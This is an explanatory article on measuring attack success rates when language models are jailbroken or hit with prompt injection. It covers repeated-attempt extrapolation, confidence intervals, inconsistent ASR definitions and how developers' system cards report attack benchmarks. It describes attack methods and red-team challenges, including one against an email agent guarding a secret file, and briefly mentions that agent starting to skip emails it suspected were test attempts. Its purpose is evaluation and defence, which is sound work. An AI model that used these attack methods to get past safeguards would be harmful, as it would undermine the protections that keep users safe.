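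Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on records of programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and report that it came closer to the measured curves than a power-law fit or an older Beta fit that sorts observed rates into bins. They also simulated 64 items with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a total budget of 256 attempts. For the share at 1,000 attempts, their method's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 0.4 points with equal attempts and 0.2 with their allocation rule. The older fit's error was about 17 points with equal attempts and 5 with the allocation rule, so most of the improvement came from the likelihood. The simulation suited the method, because an even spread is a Beta distribution with a = b = 1.

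In a harder simulation, half the items had p = 0.3 and the other half had p = 0. The true share levels off at 50%, but the fitted mixture overestimated it when every item got the same number of attempts, because the fit could not separate impossible items from very hard ones. The allocation rule helped by directing most attempts to the items that had never succeeded. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction may stay wrong even with unlimited attempts if the real probabilities do not follow a Beta distribution. Impossible requests make the prediction too high, whereas a distribution like Biroli's, with fewer extremely hard requests, makes it too low.

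All these methods assume that p stays fixed for each request, so they don't cover attackers who learn from earlier refusals. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. They also warn that they could check predictions only up to 10,000 attempts per item, while AI companies need predictions for budgets several orders of magnitude larger.

### Why intervals should resample items

Testers learn little about other items by repeating attempts on one item. Suppose half of a set of 100 requests always succeed and the other half never do, and the testers make 100 attempts on each. If they treat the 10,000 results as independent, they get a success rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 point. But attempts after the first on each request add no information, so the testers have only 100 independent observations, and the interval should be about ±10 points.

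Statisticians express this loss as the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of attempts per item and ρ is the intraclass correlation. This correlation is 0 if every item has the same p and 1 if each item always gives the same result. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would estimate the average success rate equally precisely. In the Beta mixture, ρ is 1/(a + b + 1), or 0.28 for the random attack on GPT-4.1-mini. With 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, the 15,900 attempts estimate the average only as precisely as about 540 independent ones would.

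*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how much this correction can matter in a ranking of ten models on a test of 12,032 questions from 14 subjects. Questions on the same subject tend to favour the same model. After correcting for this, the paper could not distinguish the two models in five or six of the nine neighbouring pairs in nearly all of its resampled data sets.

Testers can get an interval without a formula by using a *cluster bootstrap*. From a set of 159 requests, a computer draws 159 at random with replacement, keeping all the attempts on each one, so some requests appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the ASR@k for the new set, then repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. If the ASR@k comes from an extrapolation, the computer should refit the parameters each time.

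Resampling should draw whole groups of related results, and these groups may be larger than a single item. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, a 2026 paper, compares results on 154 test cases built from 24 source tables, and therefore resamples the tables. Similarly, if a set of harmful requests contains several versions of the same request, those versions should be drawn together. In the open competition with 464 participants, attempts were related both by scenario and by participant, so resampling only scenarios or only participants would still give too narrow an interval.

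An interval computed by resampling covers only the kinds of variation that are resampled. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averages the results from three training runs for each problem and then resamples the problems. The paper notes that its interval does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the models again.

For the anchored formula, Feng and colleagues give an interval that reflects the uncertainty in a but treats the ASR@n as exactly known. If the ASR is 75% at 100 attempts on 159 requests, resampling the requests gives an interval of about ±7 points. With a = 0.37, the interval at 1,000 attempts is about ±3 points, even if a is exactly right. That margin is larger than the mean prediction error of 1.66 points, which did not include uncertainty about the choice of requests.

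Whether to include that uncertainty depends on the question. A developer who cares only about those 159 requests can keep the set fixed. With 10,000 attempts on each request, the remaining uncertainty is tiny. Anyone drawing conclusions about harmful requests in general has to resample the requests. Even then, the interval assumes that the 159 are a random sample of harmful requests, but people usually choose them by hand.

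When the total number of attempts is fixed, testing more requests is often better than making more attempts per request. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated the exponent most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. The gain was slight in their real data, which had only 159 requests. With about 8,000 total attempts, the mean prediction error was 2.3 points for 40 requests and 2.2 for all 159.

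The bootstrap also works poorly with small or lopsided samples, as *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) notes. If none of 50 requests succeeded, every resampled set also has an ASR of zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For simple proportions, the paper uses the Wilson interval, which works better near 0 and 1. In this example, it runs from 0% to 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and proposes a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

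### When no attempt succeeds

An item with no successes in 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, but its true success rate, p, may be higher. If p were 3%, 100 failures in a row would occur about 5% of the time, so p could plausibly be anything up to about 3%. In general, the upper 95% confidence limit on p after n failures and no successes is close to 3/n (the rule of three). Even after 100 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts could therefore be as high as about 95%.

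That is a worst case. A forecast needs an assumption about which values of p were likely to begin with. If every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely, the chance of a success in the next 100 attempts is 50%. If p was drawn from the Beta mixture that Feng and colleagues fitted for the random attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the chance is 22%. The chance is lower still if some requests can never succeed. The other requests in the set therefore help estimate the chance for one that has never succeeded, although repeated attempts on them do not.

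Suppose none of 159 requests succeeded in 100 attempts each. Applying the rule of three to all 15,900 attempts puts the average success probability below 0.02%, but only if every request has the same p. Without that assumption, the rule applies only to the 159 requests. Up to 3/159, or 1.9%, of similar requests could then succeed within 100 attempts. If those requests succeeded on every attempt, the average success probability could also be as high as 1.9%. The two limits differ by a factor of 100, the number of attempts per request.

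Missed successes raise the limit further. If the judge recognises only 80% of successes, the limit of 3% for a single item becomes 3.7%.

### Six thousand failed emails

In February 2026, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited readers of the technology forum Hacker News to email an AI agent and try to trick it into revealing a secret file. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had short instructions not to reveal the file. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders after three days. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people, none of whom obtained the secret.

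The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.05% for the chance that one email succeeds. At that rate, another 6,000 emails would still have a 95% chance of producing at least one leak. But even this limit is valid only if the 6,000 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, and they were far from meeting those conditions. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that looked like further attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise.

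The commenter jimrandomh had predicted such a problem in the Hacker News thread, which the organiser opened as cuchoi (2026). The agent would see many attempts each time it checked its email, and the clumsy ones would make the subtle ones easier to recognise. An agent that receives one malicious email among ordinary messages has no clumsy attempts to compare it with. If only the first 500 emails are relevant to an agent that does not yet suspect a test, the upper limit rises to 0.6%, and even that is too low if the agent read those emails in batches.

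The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones people sent. Irarrázaval says most were single messages, and he considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers have made such attacks much harder, but warns that 6,000 failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail.

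Finally, all the emails had the same target, so the challenge tested one item. In the open competition described earlier, participants broke the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and failed in the other 24. An agent can therefore resist many attacks on one task and still fail on others, and more emails about the same secret file could not have shown how many other tasks the agent would have failed.

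## What attack success rate has meant and when two rates can be compared

Suppose testers write three attack prompts, texts into which they can insert any harmful request, and try each prompt once on each of the same ten requests. The first prompt succeeds on requests 1 to 4, the second on requests 4 to 6, and the third on requests 1 and 7. Nine of the 30 attempts, or 30%, succeed. The best single prompt succeeds on 40% of the requests, and 70% of the requests succeed with at least one prompt. Researchers have published all three kinds of figure as attack success rates.

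### Six quantities with one name

Chouldechova and colleagues collected definitions from papers on *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. They distinguish six estimands:

| What the testers try | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| One response per request | Share of requests that succeed on that attempt |
| k responses per request | Share of requests with at least one success |
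| Several attack prompts, developed on other requests | Share of requests on which at least one prompt succeeds |
| Several settings of the model, such as its temperature | Share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds |
| Several attack prompts, developed on other requests | Success rate of the best single prompt |
| Several attack prompts, developed on the test requests themselves | Success rate of the best single prompt |

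Some rates count a request as successful if at least one prompt works on it, so different requests can succeed with different prompts. A best-prompt rate is instead the success rate of the single prompt that works on the most requests. Both generally rise with the number of prompts tried, so a rate over 50 prompts is not comparable with a rate over five, even if the definition is the same.

Papers have used the label "Top-1" for different rates. Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 attack methods, use it for the share of requests where at least one attempt succeeds, which would be 70% in the example above. The paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the success rate of the best single prompt, which would be 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, so readers may be unable to tell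 which rate a paper reports.

Measuring a prompt on the requests used to select it overstates its success rate. Suppose testers have ten prompts, each with a 30% chance of success on any request, and try them all on 50 requests. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will average about 40%. On 50 new requests, the same prompt would average 30%. Papers may call a test on new requests a "transfer" test, but they also use that word for attacks developed on one model and tried on another.

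### What the testers repeat

Even "at least one success in ten" is ambiguous, because the testers may have collected ten responses to the same text, written ten different texts, tried ten model settings, or asked the judge about the same response ten times.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 384 different attacks on a simulated application. They ran each attack 50 times with the same wording, collecting a new response each time, for a total of 19,200 attempts. GPT-4o also simulated the application and judged whether each attack succeeded. Each attack had its own success rate, so the item was the attack text, not the harmful request. Many of these rates were close to zero, but a smaller group of attacks succeeded considerably more often.

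The average of the 384 rates estimates the same quantity as the success rate from trying every attack once. The extra runs show how the successes are distributed across attacks. Suppose that every attack from one generator succeeds 10% of the time, while one in ten attacks from another always succeeds and the rest never do. Both generators have a one-attempt rate of 10%. But an attacker who reuses an attack that has worked once will succeed every time if it came from the second generator, and only 10% of the time if it came from the first.

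Freenor and colleagues argue that attackers with limited time must choose between repeating old attacks and trying new ones, and that successes are more "discoverable" when more attacks have high individual rates, even if the average is the same. The example doesn't support this. An attacker who tries ten different attacks once each has a 65% chance of at least one success with either generator. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen attack ten times has a 65% chance with the first generator and only 10% with the second. High individual rates make a success easier to reproduce, which matters for sharing or reusing an attack, but they don't make the first success easier to find.

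Fifty runs also leave some uncertainty about each attack's success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±14 percentage points. Freenor and colleagues say that more repetitions barely changed their estimates.

Judging can be repeated too. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack fell from 96% to 80%. Some passages describe the repetitions as new attempts with the same attack prompt, but the drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero, so it must have come from changes in the judge's verdicts.

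Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that a single verdict overstates success is true only if the responses with mixed verdicts are harmless. If a judge recognises a truly harmful response 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so the strict rule will discard most such successes. An "at least one" rule would almost certainly count a borderline response that the judge flags half the time. The experiment also used only ten requests, so a single changed result could move a rate by ten percentage points.

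### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate their argument with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe only the patients in the trial, so to call the new treatment better, researchers have to generalise to other patients and argue that three-year survival is a suitable measure of "better". The comparison would not support that claim if one figure measured survival after two years and the other after three, even if the trial enrolled more patients.

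Their first condition, *conceptual coherence*, is that comparing the two estimands would answer the question if both were known exactly. To check this, testers have to state what counts as a success, which population of requests they mean, and under what conditions the attacker works, including the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a statement a *probabilistic threat model*.

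The second condition, *measurement validity*, is that each reported rate measures its estimand well. This condition fails if the judge's error rates differ between systems, or if most of the supposedly harmful requests are harmless.

Using the same procedure for both rates is not enough to meet these conditions. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the test questions, the test no longer measures what it measured in the old version. The procedures also don't always have to be identical. Testers measuring toxic speech in Canada need different methods for English and French, but they can compare the results if both methods apply the same definition.

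The population of requests causes a similar problem when one model's rates differ between subjects. A model may comply more often with requests about adult content than with requests for hate speech only because the testers wrote easier requests on the first subject. If the testers had drawn both sets from what users actually ask, the comparison would show which kind of undesirable response is more common in practice, but not which safeguard is stronger.

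An earlier workshop version, *Red Teaming*, was stricter, saying that such rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper presents its two conditions as sufficient for a comparison. They are not necessary, because a reader can sometimes work out the direction of the distortion. Suppose one system fails on 60% of requests after one attempt, and another fails on 40% of the same requests after ten. If the judge is reliable, the first system is more vulnerable at any number of attempts from one to ten, since more attempts could not lower its rate and fewer could not raise the other system's. This reasoning doesn't help when the side with more attempts also has the higher rate, as in the published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examine first.

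### A rate of 0.89 against a rate of 0.31

Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves each request unchanged and samples many responses. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, they sampled 392 responses per request across 49 model settings. They reported an ASR of 0.89 on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an older method called GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

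GCG had produced a sequence of 500 texts for each request, but Huang and colleagues collected a response only to the last one. For their own method, a scoring program picked the most promising of the 392 responses to each request, and a separate judge then decided whether it was a success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that judging all the responses raised the rate only modestly. The 0.89 for Huang and colleagues' method is therefore close to the share of requests with at least one success in 392 attempts, while the 0.31 for GCG is a one-attempt rate.

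If attempts are independent, a share of 0.89 after 392 attempts is compatible with an average success probability per attempt of anywhere from 0.6% to 89%. The published figures therefore do not show which method is better when both get the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 texts works. That would equalise the number of responses but not the computing power used, because GCG needs extra computation to develop each text.

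Comparing the two methods at one attempt each would also be fairer. In the rerun described below, unaltered requests to the same model had a one-attempt rate of about 0.2 under most settings, lower than GCG's 0.31. The two methods might therefore rank in the opposite order for an attacker with a single attempt. This comparison is rough because the rerun used a different numerical format, and perhaps different requests, from the test that produced the 0.31.

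### A level one-attempt rate and a rising best-of-49 rate

Huang and colleagues changed the model's settings and repeated the requests at the same time. To separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same 100 harmful requests and collected 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. They also tested two higher temperatures.

On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the responses more varied. Chouldechova and colleagues traced this to the success probabilities of individual requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of the others moved from practically zero to a small positive probability. The invented half-immune and even systems differ in the same way. Their one-attempt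 rates are equal, but more requests eventually succeed in the even system because none is immune.

The results contradict part of Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable, if "vulnerable" refers to a single attempt. The setting can still matter a great deal for someone who asks 49 times. The finding is clearer for the 13B model than for the 7B model, whose one-attempt rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

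### Plain repetition as a baseline

In the third case, Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 attempts per request, and a request counted as a success if any attempt succeeded. The baseline was a single response to each unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline rate was 0.31 and the best method reached 0.88, with a margin of 0.04. Most of the other methods stayed below 0.6.

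Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline with the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had published, but allowed 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, and got a rate of 0.83. On these figures, the best method's lead over unaltered requests shrinks from 57 percentage points to five, and most of the specialised methods succeed less often than submitting the same unaltered request repeatedly.

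The comparison has its own weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that they used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, so part of the increase may come from the temperature and not from the repetition. The paper also gives the model as the 7B version in the main text but the 13B version in an appendix.

The repeated-request experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, addresses the doubt about temperature because it used 0.8, the default in the software they ran. With one response each, none of the unaltered requests succeeded according to any of the three judges. After 100 responses, the rates were 50% to 100%, so repetition alone raises the success rate even at an ordinary temperature.

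The 0.83 that Chouldechova and colleagues reported may be too high, because they used the classifier released by Huang and colleagues. With that same classifier, Nguyen and colleagues got 80% where a stricter judge gave 50%. A stricter judge might have lowered the 0.83 by a similar amount, though it might also have lowered the specialised methods' rates.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers who allow an attack five responses per request run two baselines with the unaltered request, one with a single response and one with five. The difference between the baseline success rates measures the effect of the extra attempts, and comparing the attack with the five-response baseline shows how much the attack itself adds.

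This baseline would also help to interpret rates that combine several settings of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two adjustable attacks on 100 requests and compared the average setting, the best setting, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded:

| Attack and model | Settings | Average | Best | At least one |
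|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three. They take the gap between the last two columns as evidence that different settings succeed on different requests, so a defender who looks only at the best setting would miss some vulnerable requests. But trying 36 settings also means making at least 36 attempts. Because they ran each setting only once, we can't tell from their data how many of the additional requests would have succeeded if they had repeated the best setting.

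The average success rate depends on which settings the testers include. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, six settings had success rates between 49% and 81%, and none of the other 30 exceeded 28%. Leaving out those 30 would have raised the average from 16% to 66%. Maple and colleagues therefore ask researchers to list the settings they tried and say how they weighted them.

### When attackers have many attempts

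Real attackers can try again, so a success rate after 392 attempts may describe the danger better than a rate after one. Feng and colleagues made this argument in favour of large budgets. It is sound, and it doesn't conflict with Chouldechova and colleagues' criticism. "At least one success in k responses" is one of the six estimands, and a developer worried about persistent attackers has good reason to measure it. Huang and colleagues' mistake was to compare such a rate with a one-attempt rate and attribute the whole difference to the method.

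One of the two assumptions behind a high-k rate is that the attacker can recognise a success among hundreds of failures. This may be harder for someone who needs correct technical instructions than for someone who wants an insult. Huang and colleagues' method partly accounted for this difficulty, because their scoring program had to choose a response before the judge ruled.

The other assumption is that nobody stops the attacker. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that every call gives a deployed system another chance to detect and stop the attack. The paper proposes reporting a second rate alongside the usual one, in which successes that took more calls count for less.

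Detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed. If each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, the chance of ever succeeding from that account falls to about 50%. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting it closed, the chance of success falls to about 9%. An attacker who can open new accounts gets more chances, and one who has downloaded an open model can't be cut off by a provider. The right discount for extra calls therefore depends on the attacker.

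He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, instead give every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target model and report the success rate at each number of calls up to that maximum. They chose calls because every attack needs them and testers can count them even on commercial models, where the amount of computation is secret. They tested 11 existing attacks on 200 requests, with up to 100 calls per request. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one attack had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for another, but after 100 calls the first had reached 91.5% and the second 96.0%.

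Some rows of the comparison by He and colleagues still have unequal budgets. They tried one attack's eight fixed templates once each but allowed the Best-of-N attack up to 100 calls. Over five models, the templates averaged 90.7% and Best-of-N averaged 81.3%. The conclusion still holds, because the templates had the higher rate with fewer attempts and would have done at least as well with 100 calls.

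Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can still differ in other respects. In He and colleagues' tests, the attack that needed the fewest calls to the target averaged about four per request, but it made many more calls to a second model that prepared its prompts. Those extra calls would matter little to an attacker who can run the second model cheaply, but a researcher who pays for every call might rank the attacks differently.

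Giving two attacks the same limit on responses can also change an attack itself. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B. The first got one response per request and had a success rate of 32%. The second ran five searches of up to five rounds each and had a success rate of 64%. When both were limited to five responses, the first attack's rate rose to 66% and the second's fell to 16%. The limit left the second attack with one search instead of five, so it lost four of its starting points as well as most of its attempts. Nguyen and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the effects of these two losses.

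Testers who see the results at every budget could publish only the result that favours their method. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends choosing the budgets before the test and reporting the results for all of them. It also recommends reporting the per-attempt results and the rule for what happens when an attack succeeds early.

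## How developers and government evaluators report repeated attempts

Some developers and government evaluators now publish success rates for more than one number of attempts, so readers can see how fast the rate rises with additional attempts. But they define an attempt differently and often change the test from one model to the next.

### A government test with 25 attempts

In January 2025, CAISI published results from a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, the agent encounters hidden instructions while working on a legitimate task for its user. AgentDojo normally measures an attack with a single attempt. CAISI made 25 attempts, which raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%.

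The extra attempts raised the rate less than the growth formula predicts. If every attempt had been independent with a 57% chance of success, two attempts would have reached 82%. The average after 25 attempts was only 80%, so nearly half of the cases that failed on the first attempt must have also failed on the other 24. This is likely because CAISI seems to have repeated each attack in the same wording, so only the model's randomness could change the result.

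Better attacks raised the success rate more than repetition did. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of user tasks from the office environment and tested them on the remaining tasks. On those remaining tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Using separate tasks for testing avoids most of the bias that comes from measuring an attack on the tasks used to develop it. A report that gives the number of attempts but not how the attacks were developed would leave out the larger effect.

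### Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts

AI developers usually publish such results in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm behind the open competition with 464 participants. Gray Swan took attacks that people had written in an earlier contest and kept those that worked on several models. It then measured the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

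The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. The table compares them with three simple models of how the rate might grow.

| Attempts | Reported | Equal, independent attempts | Beta mixture | Some scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 85% | 61% |

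If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, almost every scenario would have had at least one success within 100 attempts. The measured rate is only slightly below this prediction at ten attempts but 36 points below it at 100, so the scenarios must differ greatly in difficulty. A Beta mixture that matches the measured rates at one and ten attempts also predicts too high a rate at 100. The last column assumes that each attempt has a 7.7% chance of success in 61% of the scenarios and no chance in the others. It matches the rates at one and ten attempts by construction and comes within about two points of the rate at 100.

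Other mixtures would fit the three numbers equally well, so one correct prediction doesn't prove that 39% of the scenarios were immune. Even if they were, they might be immune only to the attacks in this benchmark's fixed pool. Every attempt uses an attack from that pool, so if no attack in it works on a scenario, more attempts won't break it, but a newly written attack might.

VentureBeat also misreports the same three figures as results for coding tests by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. In Anthropic's table for that test, the rate on Opus 4.5 is 0.3% to 0.7% for one attempt and 10.0% to 17.5% for 200. The lower figures are for extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. A reader of the VentureBeat article would overestimate the risk per attempt to programmers who use the model by a factor of about ten.

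Anthropic's next card, for Opus 4.6, changes Opus 4.5's figure after 100 attempts on ART from 63.0% to 16.5%. The new figure covers only indirect attacks, in which the malicious instructions are hidden in outside material such as an email. Anthropic and Gray Swan had also corrected grading errors. The earlier card had separate charts for indirect attacks and for all attacks combined, and it is unclear which one the 63.0% came from. Opus 4.5's drop could therefore come mostly from the change in attacks or mostly from the corrected grading.

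The corrected test had 19 scenarios, so each one is worth 5.3 percentage points. The success rate against Opus 4.6 after 100 attempts was 14.8% without extended thinking and 21.7% with it, a gap of little more than one scenario. Anthropic says it is still investigating why thinking made the model less resistant. If attempts succeed in about three of 19 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the rate across similar scenarios runs from about 6% to 38%. Anthropic did not find the same pattern in its other tests of this kind, which also suggests that the gap may be due to chance.

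### What Anthropic counted as an attempt

Anthropic's cards also cover coding, browsing and the use of a graphical interface, where the model operates a screen as a person would. The attempts in these tests differ in more than their number:

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, indirect attacks | 19 | 1, 10 and 100 | Pool written by contest participants |
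| Coding | 40 | 200 | Automated attacker |
| Graphical interface | 14 | 200 | Automated attacker |
| Browser, Opus 4.5 card | not given | 100 | Automated attacker |
| Browser, Opus 4.6 card | 389 | 10 | Automated attacker |
| Browser, Opus 5 card | 129 | 10 | Professional red-teamers |

Results on the graphical interface test depended heavily on the attacker. The Opus 4.5 card reports that the model, with extended thinking, had no failures in 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. If those 2,800 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rule of three would put the success probability below about 0.1%. For the Opus 4.6 card, Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker, and Opus 4.5, again with extended thinking, failed on 28.0% of attempts and 78.6% of scenarios. The earlier result therefore reflected the first attacker's limits at least as much as the model's robustness.

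The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of single attempts, and within 200 attempts it succeeded at least once in 11 of the 14 scenarios (78.6%). With additional safeguards, these rates were 9.7% and 57.1%. If each attempt had been independent with the same 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after only eight attempts.

The safeguards cut the one-attempt rate nearly in half but protected only three more scenarios, and even that gain is uncertain with only 14 scenarios. If these are treated as a sample of similar scenarios, the interval is about 52% to 92% for 11 of 14 and 33% to 79% for eight of 14.

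The label "1 attempt" in these tables is also misleading. One attempt on each of 14 scenarios can only produce a multiple of 7.1%, so the 17.8% must be an average over many more attempts. In the later card for Opus 5, Anthropic renamed the "1 attempt" and "200 attempts" columns "attempts" and "scenarios", and defined the first as the share of all attempts that succeeded. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, an average over 200 attempts may be well above the chance of success on the first attempt.

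Combining figures from different system cards into a trend can be misleading. Attackers succeeded in 2.06% of the browser scenarios against Opus 4.6 and 63% (81 of 129) against the newer Opus 4.8, when both models used extended thinking and had no additional safeguards. Between the two tests, Anthropic replaced the automated attacker with professional red-teamers and chose new scenarios. The earlier test also counted only attacks that the model encountered while browsing, whereas Anthropic selected the new scenarios so that the model would always encounter the attack.

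The judge also changed between versions of the test. For the Opus 4.5 card, a smaller Claude model decided whether a browser attack had worked, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have produced false positives. Later versions used a program that checks what happened in the simulated browser. False positives probably had a limited effect on the first version's results because Anthropic reported the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments with at least one success.

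In coding, Opus 4.6 had no failures in 200 attempts per scenario, while Opus 4.8 with extended thinking failed at least once in 23 of 40 scenarios. These tests also used different attackers. The Opus 4.6 card describes an attacker that refined its attacks over the 200 attempts. The attacker in the Opus 5 card had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before testers used it on the new ones. Anthropic does not name those earlier models, but if Opus 4.8 was one of them, comparing it with Opus 5 is also unfair, because the attacker had already adapted to Opus 4.8.

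### Similar rates, different spread

The Opus 5 card is more useful than the earlier ones in one respect, because it gives the share of attempts and the number of scenarios side by side. Opus 5 with extended thinking had almost the same success rate per attempt in two of the tests, each with 200 attempts per scenario and no added safeguards:

| | Coding | Graphical interface |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 0.56% | 0.54% |
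| Approximate number of successes | 45 of 8,000 | 15 of 2,800 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 |
| Expected share if all attempts were alike | 67% | 66% |
| Measured share | 33% | 7% |

All 15 successes on the graphical interface came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. A developer could study that scenario and perhaps fix the weakness. The 45 successes in coding were spread over 13 scenarios and may have several causes. Readers could not have seen this difference from the per-attempt rate or the number of attempts.

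The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *probes* are filters that inspect the data an agent receives and flag suspected attacks. On the coding test, they lowered the per-attempt rate for another model, Claude Mythos 5, from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 successes to 33, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from eight to 11. The probes are unlikely to have made any scenario easier to attack. With so few successes, chance alone could have spread them over more scenarios in the run with probes.

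### Opus 5 and its competitors

By the time Opus 5 came out, Claude models had scored at or near the best possible level on ART for several releases. Anthropic therefore replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan and Anthropic built with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and other developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, about 40 per scenario. As with ART, the attacks come from human participants, and the organisers chose those that worked on several models. The maximum number of attempts fell from 100 to 15.

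The table gives the chance of at least one success:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | | 43.9% |

Anthropic writes that Sol is ten times as likely to fail as Opus 5, but that ratio is for 15 attempts. For one attempt, the ratio is about 15, though it could be anywhere from 12 to 21 because the 0.2% figure is rounded. With enough attempts, the ratio would shrink towards one if every scenario eventually produced a failure on both models.

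Anthropic also notes that one attempt on Sol succeeds more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. This comparison is stronger because Sol had the higher rate despite fewer attempts. The testers ran the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would have lowered Sol's rate, so they can't explain why it was higher.

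The choice of attacks could still have favoured some models over others. Anthropic warns that the figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable because participants in the contest that supplied the benchmark had developed attacks against that model. Any other model they had attacked there would have the same disadvantage.

The 0.6-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 corresponds to about a sixth of one scenario, which is weak evidence that Opus 5 is the most robust model tested. The 18-point difference between Opus 5 and Sol corresponds to five scenarios.

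### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

In browser tests of Opus 5, with ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios, no attack succeeded against *auto mode*, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode adds a second filter to the probes and can block dangerous actions. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 used extended thinking and 15 when it did not. The zero result attracted attention, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents it as near-immunity, though it applies only to auto mode.

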